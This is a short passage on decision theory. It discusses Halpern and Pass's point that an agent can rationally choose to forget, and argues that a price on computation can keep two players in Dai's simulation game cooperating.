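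Later, Halpern and Pass (2019) pointed out in *Sequential equilibrium in computational games* that an agent can rationally choose to forget if computation lowers its utility, because remembering could lower it too. Forgetting the simulation would help Dai's faster player only if the slower player could rely on the faster player to forget.

A price on computation might even help Dai's two players. The faster player gains at most 2 by simulating a cooperator and then defecting. If the simulation costs more than 2 and the slower player knows this, the slower player has no reason to expect a simulation, and their choices stay correlated. Both can then cooperate and get 3 without running a simulation.
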